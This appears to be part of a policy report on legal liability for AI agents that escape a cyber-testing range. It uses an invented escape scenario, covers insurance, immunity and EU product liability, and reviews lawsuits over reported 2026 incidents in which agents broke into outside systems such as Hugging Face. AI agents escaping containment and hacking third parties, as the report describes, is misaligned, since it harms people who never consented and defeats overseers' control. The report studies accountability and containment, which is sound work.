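Because an unauthorised test is a crime, professional testers first have the owner sign a letter that names the systems, dates and testers. A contract sets out who pays if something breaks. A utility can consent only to attacks on its own servers, so third parties, such as the cloud company that hosts its billing system or the contractor who maintains its controllers, have to agree separately.

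The EU's DORA makes the tested bank or insurer responsible for limiting the damage from its own test. The firm remains fully responsible for compliance even when a technology supplier takes part. Article 27 requires testers to show expertise, to hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct, and to provide independent assurance that they manage the risks properly. They must also have professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims from people harmed by a professional's mistakes, and it must cover misconduct and negligence.

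Testing on a replica requires fewer consents than testing on a live system because the host owns the target. The utility still has to let the host copy its settings, and equipment licences may restrict testing. The AI developer has to agree to run its model without the cyber classifier. If an agent escapes the range, these agreements do not cover the outside systems it reaches, because their owners have not consented.

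The insurance rule needs the most adjustment for AI. A court is less likely to find a program negligent than a human tester, so an insurer could argue that an agent's break-in was nobody's mistake. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. A testbed's contracts should therefore require a policy that expressly covers the acts of agents run by the insured. The policy should also cover the legal problems besides unauthorised access that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists in the 2026 incidents, including fake identities and malicious software packages.

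### An invented escape from the example range

Suppose staff at the example range forget to disconnect a contractor's remote link from one utility's controller. An agent follows the link to the contractor's service platform, overwrites its settings and disables it for three days. The contractor serves 40 utilities and never consented to a test. It spends $150,000 on repairs and loses $450,000 in business, but nobody is hurt. PNNL hosts the range, a security company built the harness, and the model runs on its developer's servers with the cyber classifier off.

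In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing agency, product liability, contract and statutory law to cases involving AI agents. An agent itself cannot pay damages or appear in court.

The contractor would probably sue the host first, because the host left the link connected. If the host's staff were federal employees, the contractor could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for government negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. The exclusion would probably cover the choice to build the testbed or to admit a powerful model, but probably not leaving a cable connected against a specific written order, because the order left the staff no choice. A federal host is thus legally safer if its rules are vague, although good containment requires specific ones.

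PNNL's staff are not federal employees, however. The non-profit Battelle runs the laboratory under contract, and the Act does not cover government contractors. The contractor could sue Battelle for ordinary negligence. Battelle might argue that it had followed the government's directions, but that defence would fail if it had not. If Battelle lost, the Energy Department would probably reimburse it under the usual terms for its laboratories, unless the managers had acted in bad faith.

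In Britain, a host like AISI is part of a government department. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue departments for their employees' negligence much as they would sue a company, with no exclusion as broad as the American one. Criminal statutes do not usually bind the Crown itself, but individual officials can face charges if they knew the access was unauthorised, and on these facts nobody knew.

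The kind of loss could be a bigger obstacle to the contractor's claim than immunity. English courts rarely make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, and many American states have a similar rule. The contractor has a fair chance of recovering the $150,000 if the court treats overwritten settings as damage to property, but it might get little of the $450,000.

The contractor could not easily use the CFAA against the AI company, which can cite the Perplexity ruling and the statute's bar on civil claims for negligent design of software. The contractor would be left with negligence or product liability claims under state law. The company would say that the host had asked for an unfiltered model and promised to contain it, while the contractor would point to the escapes of 2026. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI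 system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. A British claim would also depend on negligence, since the UK's product liability law covers injuries and damage to private property but not a company's lost business.

The harness builder's liability depends on what it promised. If its software was supposed to end a run when traffic reached an unlisted address and didn't, the contractor has a strong claim against the builder, and so does the host under its contract with the builder. The contractor cannot simply treat the agent as the builder's employee. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act only if the employee broke a legal duty, and an agent has no legal duties to break. The institute proposes giving agents such duties.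 Until the law does so, the contractor has to find a person who was careless.

If the utility left the link out of its records, the host will blame it, and the contractor may sue it under their maintenance agreement, which probably forbids letting others use the connection. A small town should not join a testbed that could expose it to such a claim, so the host should promise to cover these claims against its members unless they deliberately hid something.

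In most cases, the insurers owe nothing directly to the contractor. They pay what their customers owe, up to the policy limits. The contractor's own insurer may pay the contractor first and then pursue the others in its place. If the harness builder became insolvent, the UK's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 would let the contractor claim from the builder's insurer.

Here is how the bill might fall if a court found the host 60% to blame:

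| Who pays (invented figures) | Share of blame | No immunity | Host immune, others pay only their share | Host immune, others liable for everything | Only repairs recoverable, no immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 60% | $360,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Harness builder | 25% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $375,000 | $37,500 |
| AI company | 10% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Utility | 5% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $7,500 |
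| Contractor receives | | $600,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |

American states differ on whether each defendant pays only its own share. In England, a claimant can usually recover the whole sum from any one defendant, which then has to collect from the others. The harness builder should worry most about government immunity, because it could have to pay $375,000 when it is only a quarter to blame. With a $50,000 excess, its insurer would cover $325,000 of that. If the policy excluded AI, the builder would pay the full $375,000 itself.

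### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, a household would have stronger rights than the contractor. Directive 2024/2853 requires national rules to treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume the defect if the claimant shows it is likely.

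Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so it does not cover the contractor's $600,000. A family made ill by untreated water could claim, though it might have no claim against the developer of an unreleased model, because the model arguably has not reached the market. The 1985 rules still apply to controllers sold before the start date. The directive exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially.

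The directive may matter more for the flaws a testbed finds than for escapes. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. In the earlier invented timeline, the host told the manufacturer about the controller's flaw on day 5. If an attacker used the flaw a year later and no update had appeared, that report would be strong evidence against the manufacturer. Manufacturers may therefore want to slow down or dispute the host's reports, so the host has another reason to keep a dated record of them.

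*UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's October budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The consultation will build on the Law Commission's current review of product liability. In the US, a bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin would class AI systems as products so that people could bring liability claims over them (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

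### What followed the incidents of 2026

The June 2026 executive order told the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the relevant statutes as the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and expect the Justice Department to bring cases. The order also mentions people who use AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. It creates no new offence and does not change what prosecutors must prove, so it is aimed at criminals who use agents and provides little guidance on tests that go wrong.

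*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had followed the break-ins by 13 October. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts told the Associated Press any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. Techdirt quotes a TechCrunch warning that prosecutors might have had an easier case if the agents had hit critical infrastructure. That warning matters to a testbed's managers because every target on the example range is a copy of critical infrastructure.

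Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million and the agents' records, but neither request was a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. On 29 September, LASST, a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face had broken the state's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST sought court orders against OpenAI, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

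LASST's suit relies on the new California rule against blaming the AI. Its weak point is that LASST was not the victim, yet must show its own injury to sue under the unfair competition law. It cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. The case could fail on this point without a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of stonewalling the state's investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper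 oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Under California's approach, the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face if it can show that the company's way of testing endangered the public. A private company that ran a testbed carelessly could face the same claim. The testbed's host should agree in advance which records an investigator may see, so that secrecy about flaws in members' systems does not look like obstruction.

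Other states are also pressing OpenAI. Florida asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a group of attorneys general demanding answers from it (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

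Pinsent Masons reports that in Britain, AISI told the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities about its own incident on the day it discovered it. GitHub found that the agents had broken its terms of service, which could have supported a contract claim, but AISI found no real-world harm, so there was little to sue over.

### Safe harbour, indemnity, strict liability or insurance

Lawmakers could make a testbed's legal position clearer in four main ways. Each moves the risk to somebody else.

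| Remedy | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory safe harbour | Protect hosts and testers who follow set rules from prosecution, and perhaps from lawsuits | If it covers lawsuits, an innocent victim may get nothing |
| Government indemnity | Have the state pay claims against the host and its contractors | Contractors have less reason to be careful, and taxpayers carry an unknown risk |
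| Strict liability for the host | Make the host pay for any escape, however careful it was | The host may test only weaker models, or close |
| Compulsory insurance | Guarantee that some money is available | Insurers have little data, and may exclude AI or charge too much |

A safe harbour limited to criminal law would leave victims' civil claims intact and reassure staff who fear arrest after an accident. But staff who did not know about an escape are already unlikely to be guilty, so the safe harbour would change little unless Congress widened the CFAA. Mills reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". If that bill passed without an exception for supervised testing, a safe harbour would become essential.

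The United States already has a model for indemnity in the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957. The Act requires nuclear power companies to carry private insurance, backs that insurance with a shared industry fund, and lets the government indemnify the contractors who run its nuclear laboratories. It covers only nuclear accidents. Federal agencies generally cannot promise to pay unlimited future claims without Congress's approval, so CISA could not create a similar scheme by contract alone.

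The argument about strict liability is the hardest to settle. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told the Associated Press that the AI companies' position was a bit like owning a tiger and not locking its cage. The comparison supports a stricter rule than he may have intended, because the common law has traditionally made a tiger's keeper pay even when the cage was locked. Strict liability also suits testbeds because their staff switch off safeguards on purpose and victims can do nothing to prevent an escape. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow strict liability against the US government, so a strict liability claim against a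 federal host would need a new statute. Battelle, as a contractor, would not have this protection.

For the example range, a limited version of strict liability seems best. The host would pay outsiders for the direct costs of any escape, including lost business, without requiring them to prove carelessness. It would then recover money from the harness builder or the AI company if either had broken its contract. An escape like the invented one, costing $600,000 once in ten years, would add an average of $60,000 a year to a budget of about $2.2 million, or less than 3%. That is a reasonable expense to spare outsiders from having to go to court.

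The fund would need a cap on payouts. If the contractor's outage had stopped all 40 of its utilities from treating water, at a cost of $2 million each, the bill would have been $80 million, about seven times the testbed's five-year budget. No small host could pay that, and an insurer would probably refuse to cover it. Congress, or Parliament in Britain, would have to decide before testing starts whether the government pays for damage above the cap. If the government doesn't pay, people who never agreed to the test would bear the risk of the largest accidents.
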